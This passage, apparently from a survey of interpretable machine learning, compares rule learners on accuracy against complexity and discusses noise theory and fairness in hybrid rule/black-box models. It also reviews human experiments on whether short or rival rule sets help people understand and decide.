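Most rule learners have a setting that controls the size of the rule set. Pammer and colleagues use a penalty p for each condition, which they add to the number of mistakes to score a rule set. Lowering p step by step on the loan table gives three different rule sets.

| Penalty p | Best rule set | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | none (everyone repays) | 0 | 6 of 12 |
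| between ½ and 5 | A | 1 | 11 of 12 |
| below ½ | A, or C and D (tied with B, or C and D) | 3 | 12 of 12 |

Plotting the last column against the third gives a curve of accuracy against complexity. The first condition adds five correct cases, and the next two together add one. No setting returns a rule set with two conditions, because no rule set of that size gets more than 11 cases right.

For real data, a plot of accuracy against complexity should show accuracy on new cases, which can fall again once the extra conditions only fit coincidences in the training data. One can compare two methods at equal complexity or at equal accuracy, and one method is clearly better only if its curve is higher everywhere. Tables of results usually give a single point per method, so a method can look more accurate simply because its rule set is more complex.

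### Thirty datasets

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compares thirteen interpretable methods on 30 tabular datasets. The paper's own method grows a decision tree with soft thresholds. If the threshold for debt is 50% of income and the soft zone extends five percentage points either way, someone whose debt is 48% of income meets "at most 50%" to degree 0.7 and "more than 50%" to degree 0.3. A rule's strength is the product of the degrees to which the person meets its conditions, so several rules can contribute to one prediction.

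| Method | Average size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential tree, compact | 6 | 77.8% |
| NeuRules (rules learned by a neural network) | 19 | 79.3% |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 28 | 80.6% |
| Evidential tree, medium | 43 | 79.2% |
| Evidential tree, deep | 143 | 83.2% |
| CART (a standard tree) | 175 | 79.8% |
| Logistic regression | – | 81.1% |
| Boosted trees | – | 85.6% |
| Random forest | – | 86.6% |

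The six-rule tree trails the random forest by almost nine points. The deep tree trails it by only 3.4, but it has 143 rules with up to twelve conditions each, and few people would read that many. A larger model also isn't always more accurate, since CART has about six times as many rules as FIGS and does worse.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez call the remaining accuracy gap to the ensembles significant, but their statistical tests cover only the interpretable methods. Among those, the deep tree significantly beat every other rule learner but not logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes.

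The lead over the other rule learners may be smaller than it looks. The paper compares design options for the evidential tree on the same 30 datasets and keeps the more accurate ones, but it doesn't describe any tuning of the competing methods. One design option was whether to combine evidence from every node or only from the tree's endpoints. With every node, the deep tree's accuracy was 80.6%, the same as FIGS with 28 rules.

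### Fourteen gaps between rules and a neural network

Soegeng and colleagues tested TT-Sparse, the network whose nodes can be converted into formulas, on 28 datasets, 14 of which have two classes. They compared it with TabM, a recent, complex neural network for tabular data. The results varied widely across datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | TT-Sparse AUC | TT-Sparse conditions | TabM AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
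| Heart disease | 918 | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Credit card default | 13,272 | 0.792 | 128 | 0.788 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 |
| Eye movements | 7,608 | 0.631 | 76 | 0.680 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 |
| Jungle chess | 44,819 | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 |
| Road safety | 111,762 | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 |
| Forest cover | 423,680 | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |

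The rules give up almost no accuracy on the first four datasets, which are the kinds of data Rudin has in mind. For COMPAS, they need only nine conditions. On the last four datasets, the neural network scores 0.08 to 0.13 higher. Classy, a conventional rule list, closed more than half of the gap on road safety, but it used 1,348 conditions.

Equally accurate models aren't always short, either. Soegeng and colleagues, citing earlier research with human readers, say people stop understanding a rule set beyond about 50 conditions. TT-Sparse stayed below that limit on only four of the fourteen two-class datasets. Its model for credit card default matched the neural network's accuracy but has 128 conditions, and a reader also has to add up the weights of the formulas that are true.

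The comparison also has no random forest or boosted trees. TT-Sparse beat TabM, the neural network, on the four smallest datasets, all with 1,000 cases or fewer, but perhaps only because TabM had too little data. A random forest or boosted trees might have done better than both.

### Three ways of counting

These results and those for oblique rule boosting, a method whose conditions are weighted sums, can't be plotted on one curve because the three studies measure different things on both axes.

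| | Evidential tree | TT-Sparse | Oblique rule boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | accuracy | AUC | reduction in prediction loss |
| What counts as complexity | endpoints of a tree, or rules in a rule set | conditions, plus a constant | rules + conditions + attributes in each condition |
| Size of "A, or C and D" | 4 as a tree, 2 as a rule set | 4 | 8 |
| Strongest complex rival | random forest | neural network | none in the main comparison |
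| Tuning | not described | search over listed settings for all but one method | cross-validation of one penalty, with size varied |

Even within the first column, the same predictions can have two sizes. "A, or C and D" has two rules, while a tree that makes the same predictions has four endpoints because it also spells out who repays. So "28 rules" in one study and "99 conditions" in another don't show which model is easier to read. Researchers also tried more settings for some methods than for others. Soegeng and colleagues, for example, tried three penalties for one of the older rule learners but varied six settings for the neural network. Comparisons are safer within one study than between studies, and safer between curves than between single points.

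### Conditions that are weighted sums

One way to get more accuracy from a few rules is to let each condition combine several attributes. An ordinary condition compares one attribute with a threshold. On a chart of two attributes, its boundary is a horizontal or vertical line, so rules can follow a slanted boundary only in small steps. For example, the best boundary in the artificial dataset *twonorm* is a slanted plane through twenty dimensions. In tests by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, logistic regression classified 97.7% of cases in this dataset correctly, while the deep evidential tree classified 85.8% correctly.

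Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, allow "oblique" conditions of the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ t,

with most of the weights set to zero. The method adds one rule at a time. To find a condition, it gives each training case a label for whether the current prediction is too high or too low, and a weight for how strongly a change there would affect the loss. A logistic regression then learns to separate the two labels with a limited number of attributes. The method tries several sizes for each rule and keeps the one that does best on held-out data.

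The benchmark covers 14 datasets, some with numerical outcomes instead of classes. Behzadimanesh and colleagues measured how complex a model had to be to bring the prediction loss a given percentage below that of a model that ignores the attributes. On the *Adult* income data, the oblique rules needed a complexity of 7 for a 25% reduction, while boosting with ordinary rules needed 28. For a 75% reduction on data about forged banknotes, the figures were 5 and 35. However, ordinary rules were simpler on several datasets when the target was 25%. No method reached a 50% reduction on *Adult* within a complexity of 100.

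It is debatable whether the oblique rules are still simple. In the loan table, the single condition

2A + C + D ≥ 2

(with yes = 1 and no = 0) is true for the same people as "A, or C and D", across all sixteen profiles as well as the twelve applicants. The study counts the weighted sum's complexity as 5 and that of the two ordinary rules as 8, though most readers would surely find the ordinary rules easier. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their count reflects the memory needed to store a model, not the effort of working through it. They suggest restricting the weights to small whole numbers.

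A weighted sum can still be easy to understand if it represents a meaningful quantity. When the method works with the logarithms of weight and height, it can learn a condition on weight divided by height squared. This is the body mass index, which doctors already use and which takes many ordinary rules to approximate. By contrast, one learned condition for recognising a species of iris is "0.86 × petal length − sepal width ≥ −0.5", which is easy to check with a ruler but hard to interpret.

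### Why noise helps simple models

TT-Sparse kept up with the neural network on datasets including COMPAS and credit card default, where neither model had an AUC above 0.8. Two of the largest gaps were on jungle chess and forest cover, which the neural network classified almost perfectly. There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, start from the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given kind that are in the Rashomon set. If many complex models are nearly optimal, some simple model is likely to be among them or close to one of them. Suppose the simple models were a random sample of 1,000 complex ones. With a Rashomon ratio of 1%, the chance that none is nearly optimal is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With a ratio of one in a million, the chance that at least one is nearly optimal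 is about 0.1%.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connects this ratio to noisy labels, meaning outcomes that the attributes don't fully determine. The argument follows what people do when they train models:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case, so a model's measured error becomes less reliable.
2. Complex models then fit more of the noise, and their accuracy on new cases falls.
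3. Cross-validation reveals this, so the person training the model switches to a simpler kind, such as shallower trees.
4. Among the simpler models, a larger share is close to the best.

Flipped labels narrow the gap in error rate between a complex model and a simple one. If a random share e of the labels is flipped, a model's error rate changes from L to L(1 − 2e) + e. Suppose a complex model is wrong 5% of the time and a simple one 10%. With 20% of the labels flipped, their error rates become 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the simple model would now fall within a four-point margin of the complex one. The gap is also harder to detect. With 500 test cases, the standard error of the complex model's error rate rises from 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

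The calculation also shows a limit of the theory, because the simple model hasn't improved and the complex one would still be measurably better with enough data. The road safety dataset, with more than 100,000 cases, may be an example, since the neural network's AUC is only 0.885 but its lead is large. The eye movements dataset is also an exception, since both models have a low AUC but the gap is 0.05.

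The theory also assumes that simple models are a random sample of complex ones and that labelling errors are random flips, and neither is true in practice. If the police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, a model can learn that pattern, but the accuracy it gains this way is not worth having. The theory doesn't show how to find the good simple model either, and "simple" in its proofs needn't mean a handful of readable rules. Noise also depends on which attributes the table contains. If a lender started recording job losses, defaults might become more predictable, and a complex model might then have an advantage.

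### Rules for the easy cases

A rule-based model can leave some cases undecided. In the method of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, the strength with which a rule fires limits how much evidence it assigns to the classes. If 90% of the training cases under a rule defaulted and the rule fires with strength 0.7, it assigns 0.63 to "default" and 0.07 to "repay", leaving 0.30 uncommitted. The model keeps every class whose evidence is within the uncommitted amount of the highest. Here the gap is 0.56, so it keeps only "default". At strength 0.5, the classes get 0.45 and 0.05, with 0.50 uncommitted, so the model keeps both and abstains. Across the 30 datasets, the deep tree named a single class for 74% of cases, and its answers included the true class 92% of the time.

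A hybrid model passes the remaining cases to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* gives an example for COMPAS, in which the first matching line decides:

- no prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend
- more than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend
- one to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend
- anyone else: ask a random forest

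The share of cases that the rules decide is called the model's transparency. If t is this share, the hybrid's accuracy is

t × (accuracy of the rules on their cases) + (1 − t) × (accuracy of the black box on the rest).

Rules can be used without lowering overall accuracy if they handle only the cases where they do as well as the black box, which handles the rest. But people with hard cases then get no readable reason, and they may have the most use for one.

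The people whose cases the rules don't decide may also belong disproportionately to one group. In the COMPAS example, the rules never apply to anyone under 24, so the random forest decides all of those cases. The study compared the share of each group, by age, gender or race, whose cases the rules decided. It tested four hybrid methods on three datasets, with thousands of models per method. In several settings the difference was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules handled nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one of the methods on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally got fewer rule-based decisions than others.

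The differences in coverage between groups were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of the cases. This is partly because the share of cases the rules decide limits how large the difference can be. If two groups are the same size and the rules decide 50% of all cases, they can cover everyone in one group and no one in the other. If the rules decide 90%, the difference can't exceed 20 points. In the same middle range, hybrids of nearly equal accuracy often differed in whether they sent a given person's case to the rules or to the black box.

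This problem seems fairly easy to reduce. For two of the methods, the researchers added a requirement that coverage differ by at most five points between groups in the training data. The differences on new cases fell substantially, accuracy hardly changed, and the number of rules increased slightly at most. The requirement did little to reduce the arbitrary assignment of individuals.

### Which datasets, and whose errors

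How much accuracy a simpler evidential tree gives up also depends on the subject. The deep tree, with about 143 rules, was on average 4.0 points more accurate than the medium tree, with about 43. It gained less than two points on ten of the 30 datasets, all of them about medical diagnosis or credit. On one heart-disease dataset, it was 4.6 points worse. The largest gains were for handwritten digits (13.4 points), an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped clusters (12.8) and spoken vowels (9.3). The two trees also differ in depth and may combine evidence differently, so the number of rules may not explain the whole difference. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't report the random forest's accuracy for each dataset, so readers can't check whether its lead follows the same pattern.

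Short rules also lose accuracy when many attributes each matter a little. In another of their experiments, a neural network labelled attributes such as wing colour in photographs of 20 bird species, and a second model predicted the species from those labels. As the second model, logistic regression was 88.5% accurate and the deep tree was 86.3% accurate. When logistic regression could use only as many attributes as the tree, its accuracy fell to 74.2%. The tree was more accurate when both used few attributes, but the highest accuracy required many.

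A small difference in accuracy can be a large part of a model's improvement over a simple baseline. In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, 700 people were good risks, so approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. Logistic regression got 76.0% right and the medium tree 71.4%. The difference is only 4.6 points, but it is about three quarters of logistic regression's improvement over approving everybody.

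Average accuracy also doesn't show whom the extra errors affect. If a simpler rule set lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the extra errors could affect one applicant in a hundred in every group, or half the applicants in a group that makes up 2% of the total. "A" classifies 92% of the loan table correctly, but it fails to identify the only defaulter who had never missed a payment.

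## Whether short and varied rule sets help people

A lender who accepts a few extra mistakes to get short rules presumably expects the rules to help somebody. Counting the conditions in a rule can't show whether it helps, so researchers have run experiments with several thousand people, most of them paid volunteers online. The results depend a lot on what people had to do with the rules.

### Different uses need different tests

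| What the reader does | How to measure it | Example with the loan rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts an output | Compare her answer with the output | Would "A, or C and D" reject someone with a new account and a regular income? |
| Describes a class | Have graders check her description against the rules | Whom do the rules count as defaulters? |
| Accepts an explanation | Ask which of two rules is more plausible | Is "A" more convincing than "B"? |
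| Notices an error | Include cases the model gets wrong and see whether she overrules it | Does she lend to someone whose "missed" payment the bank had lost? |
| Makes a decision | Compare her decisions with the outcomes | Do fewer of her loans go bad? |
| Chooses between explanations | Offer rivals when the experimenter knows which is true | Does default depend on missed payments or on debt? |

A reader can do well at one of these and badly at another. Someone who has learned the rule "A" can predict its output for all twelve applicants, but the rule is wrong about P6, so if she follows it, she will lend money to someone who defaults.

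*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates three properties that are often all called "interpretability". A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. Anyone can apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days, but it makes no sense as an explanation of the weather. The rule "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to apply and fits experience, but few people would accept it as the explanation of a forecast.

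### Rule sets and rule lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method to produce rules that people can read one at a time, and tested this on 47 students in a data mining course. Each student saw either a rule set from their method or a rule list from another one, Bayesian Decision Lists, both built from the same medical records covering six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether two particular symptoms are enough to be sure that a patient has lung cancer. They also wrote two descriptions of the patients with a certain disease, which two graders marked right or wrong.

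| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Students with the list often forgot that a rule applies only to patients whom no earlier rule matched. Correct descriptions took so many words because they had to include all those exceptions. But the last two figures for the list come from very few answers. If about half the students saw the list, they wrote fewer than 50 descriptions, and 17% of those is about eight.

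The gap in correct descriptions is too large to be chance, but the list's "else if" structure may not account for all of it. The set and the list came from different algorithms, so they contained different rules, and the list had no rule for two of the six diseases. A cleaner test would compare a set and a list that make the same predictions.

The grading may also have favoured the rule set. The guidelines mention "and", "or" and "else", but not the tie-break that a rule set needs when rules for different diseases apply to the same patient. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high enough body mass index meets one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. A student could describe both diseases correctly and still not know which one the classifier would choose for this patient.

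The two-class form has no ties, so this objection doesn't apply. But sets also lose much of their advantage over lists, because the order of a list doesn't matter when every rule predicts the same class. Rudin's three rules for Broward County are a list, but all three predict an arrest, so a judge can read them as a set.

### What slows readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied one kind of complexity at a time. Their rule sets were about fictional aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rules matched an alien's symptoms to medicines in one setting and situations to foods in the other. In three separate tasks, people predicted the output for an alien, checked a suggested output, and said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a suggestion was correct.

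| What varied | Range | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts | 1 to 5 | about 6 seconds per concept |
| Lines in the rule set | 2 to 10 | about 1 second per line |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | about 2 seconds per term |
| Repetitions of the alien's features in the rules | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds each, not significant |

Size (lines and terms) had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings, while intermediate concepts had a significant effect in both. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules treat as a unit. In the loan example, defining "precarious" as "C and D" would shorten the rules to "A, or precarious". But people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a combination had a name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled it out. Lage and colleagues hadn't expected this and suggest testing whether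 it holds for familiar concepts or for ones that a rule set uses many times.

The result is a reason to be careful when a language model writes the attributes. An attribute like "shows financial fragility" probably needs a definition, unlike "blames a late payment on somebody else", which is clear without one.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer over a harder rule set. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might make more mistakes instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. People got "what if" questions wrong more often than plain predictions, and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. A rejected applicant has this kind of question, such as whether she would have got the loan if she had paid off her debt.

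Lage and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new concepts. But they tested repeated terms rather than overlap, and rules can share attributes without covering the same cases. Their experiment suggests that repetition adds little reading time, but it doesn't show whether overlapping coverage confuses people.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed both attempts at a set of three practice questions. Some may not have tried hard, but the researchers think the tasks were difficult for laypeople. The timings therefore describe readers who were already comfortable with this sort of logic, as the data mining students presumably were. Many loan applicants may need even a short rule set explained to them.

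### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Fürnkranz and colleagues doubt that people prefer short rules. They generated 158 pairs of rules about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Online workers saw the two rules side by side and said which was more plausible and how strongly they felt about it. They were told that they didn't have to check whether the rules were true.

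People showed no preference for the shorter rules in any of the four subjects. In two of them, they had a weak preference for the longer ones. (The researchers collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people in all, but these cover five experiments, of which only one was mainly about length.)

The mushroom data show why a longer rule might appeal to people. One learned rule classifies mushrooms with a foul odour as poisonous, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another algorithm found a rule with five conditions, including a white veil and a silky stalk, that covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The longer rule is slower to use but describes the mushrooms' appearance more fully. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules in this data more convincing, though a foul odour alone seems a good enough reason to avoid eating a mushroom.

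The loan table contains a similar pair. "B" and "A and B" cover the same four people, because everyone with high debt had also missed a payment. The longer rule describes those four in more detail, but it also gives a different prediction for a new applicant with high debt and no missed payments, a combination that doesn't appear in the table.

Length may also matter less than which attributes a rule uses. In earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city is pleasant to live in if many events take place there, and low ratings to a rule that required at least one music record made there and at least 22 companies. Both rules fitted the data well, but only the first suggests why a city might be pleasant.

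Other studies of model size seem to contradict one another. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite one in which larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident, and others in which people judged larger models easier to understand. The difference between performance and opinion explains much of this conflict. A longer rule takes more work to apply but can still sound more convincing. Length penalties are therefore easier to defend for saving reading time and avoiding rules that fit by coincidence than for producing explanations people like. Pleasing people is a doubtful goal anyway, since the law students in the bail experiment mostly trusted the misleading rules.

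### Decisions and errors

The largest experiments on whether a readable model improves decisions used a price formula instead of rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used two or eight attributes. Some people could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its estimate. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that nearly all the estimates were the same in every version, which meant that any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

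In the first experiment, people guessed the model's estimate, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of the price. This made it possible to measure three things separately:

- how far the guess was from the model's estimate, which shows how well people could predict the model
- how far their own estimate was from the model's, which shows how closely they followed it
- how far their own estimate was from the real price, which shows how good the decision was

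People who saw the two-attribute formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's answers. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-attribute model, and their estimates for ordinary apartments were no better in any meaningful way. Everyone with a model did better than a group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's answers.

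The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The apartment was invented and has no true price, but people who estimated its price without a model gave much lower figures than the formula did. Those who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated estimate than those who couldn't.

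| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates first | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half got a warning about unusual apartments | yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. The formula may have distracted people from the strange layout, or people who had just predicted the model's high estimate may have stuck to that number. The problem remained in the fourth experiment, which had no prediction step, so distraction seems more likely. That experiment used only the two-attribute model, so a short formula was enough to cause the problem.

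In the third experiment, the researchers also measured how much people changed their guesses after seeing the model's estimate. They divided the change by the distance between the first guess and the model's estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an estimate of $1.2 million and moves halfway, to $1 million, scores 0.5. Scores were about the same for the clear two-attribute model and the hidden eight-attribute one.

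A rule such as "missed a payment" might distract people less than a sum of prices, but that needs a separate test. In the meantime, the two remedies would be easy to try with loans. A loan officer could write down her own judgement before she sees the rules, and the software could warn her about unusual applicants, such as anyone whose profile matched no past applicant's. The warning would catch only cases that look unusual in the table, and would miss a payment that the bank recorded wrongly.

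### Letting people have the model they prefer

If readers differ in what they find helpful, one could give each of them a different model from the Rashomon set. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* with 108 people who had at least two years of management experience. Participants had to learn what affects demand for rental bikes. The study used additive models, not rule sets. An additive model has a curve for each attribute, such as the time of day, and adds up the values from the curves to make a prediction. Each model also included one to three charts for pairs of attributes.

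The researchers trained 92 such models with similar accuracy. The models differed in how detailed the curves were, how many pairs they included, whether some curves could only rise or only fall, and which of two less important attributes they left out. Each participant looked at several models and rated how helpful they were. For 53 people, an algorithm used the ratings to pick a final model, and the other 55 got one at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for the company, and the researchers scored each insight from 0 to 6.

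The insights were no better with a personalised model. They scored 1.82 on average with personalisation and 1.88 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how helpful, useful, easy or tiring they found the models.

The 53 people with personalised models ended up with 44 different ones, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign that people have distinct needs. But assigning each person one of the 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones on average, so the 44 is weak evidence of anything beyond the large number of models available. The researchers also report that people's ratings were more consistent than coin tosses. However, their measure compares each person's ratings with an even split, and a short series of tosses is often uneven, with two tosses giving the same result half the time.

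The study also provides little evidence about rival explanations. All the models shared at least three of their five attributes, so the choice was mostly how much detail to show. Both groups looked at several models before the task, so the experiment compared a preferred model with a random one rather than several models with one. The data were simple enough that most insights merely described the curves.

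This experiment gives no reason to revise the older findings. Its participants clearly preferred some models to others, but getting the one they preferred didn't improve their work. Similarly, people in the apartment study could predict the clear model better but didn't make better estimates. Rosenberger and colleagues also cite two reviews of many experiments, from 2022 and 2024, which concluded that improvements in people's performance could not be attributed to the explanations. They mention another study in which explanations helped when the designers adapted them to the user and the task.

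### Seeing several rivals at once

Iin (2025), in *VAR*, presents a tool that shows many near-equal decision trees as coloured dots on a chart, so that a developer can compare their accuracy and size. Five experts screened the trees first with their usual numerical methods and then with the tool. Their comments were favourable, and one said the colours saved considerable time. But the study had no comparison group and didn't measure time or whether anyone chose a better model. Each dot also stands for a whole tree, so the study tested sorting models by their scores more than comparing explanations.

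*A logical framework to study concept-learning biases in the presence of multiple explanations* describes a psychology experiment in which two different rules fit the examples equally well. One rule joins two features with "or", and the other joins two different features with "and". People have to work out a rule, and the experimenters look at which pair of features they use. They hypothesize that people tend to choose features that helped them explain earlier examples. If so, a credit officer who has spent years looking at missed payments would be likely to find "A" and stop looking, which is a reason to show her "B, or C and D".

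But the same habit could make her pick "A" from a list of two. *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, by Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues, discusses both sides without testing either. It argues that several models could give more balanced advice and make a biased one easier to spot, but warns that conflicting answers can confuse people and erode trust.

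Some loss of trust may be appropriate. A reader of "A" and a reader of "B, or C and D" may both feel sure about the thirteenth applicant, even though the two rule sets predict opposite outcomes. Someone who has read both knows that the records don't determine the outcome and can ask for more information. A test that only checks whether people can predict a rule set's output would not measure this benefit, because readers who saw only one rule set would still get full marks.

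Reading two or three short rule sets instead of one adds little work. In the alien experiments, another line added about a second to each answer, although those timings don't cover comparing explanations, which is harder than applying one. A greater concern is that people may choose the rule set that uses familiar attributes, sounds more detailed or avoids an embarrassing topic, and then feel more certain because they considered an alternative. It might help to have them write down which attributes they distrust, and why, before they see any rules. This idea comes from the third apartment experiment, where people committed to an estimate first, but nobody there had to choose between explanations.

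Rival rule sets seem worth showing to someone who wants to understand the borrowers and can bring in outside knowledge or collect new cases. They are much less suitable for an applicant who wants to know why a lender's rule set rejected her, because a rule set the lender didn't use would mislead her even if it were equally accurate.

None of these studies compared people given a single rule set with people given several rival ones. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run with invented data, because the experimenter would know the true rule. Half the readers would get one rule set that fits the records, sometimes the wrong one, and the other half would get two that fit. Everyone would also get the same outside information, such as that applicants often understate their debts. The experimenter could then measure how often each group settles on the true rule, how often it is confident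 in the wrong one, and how well it predicts new cases on which the two rule sets disagree.
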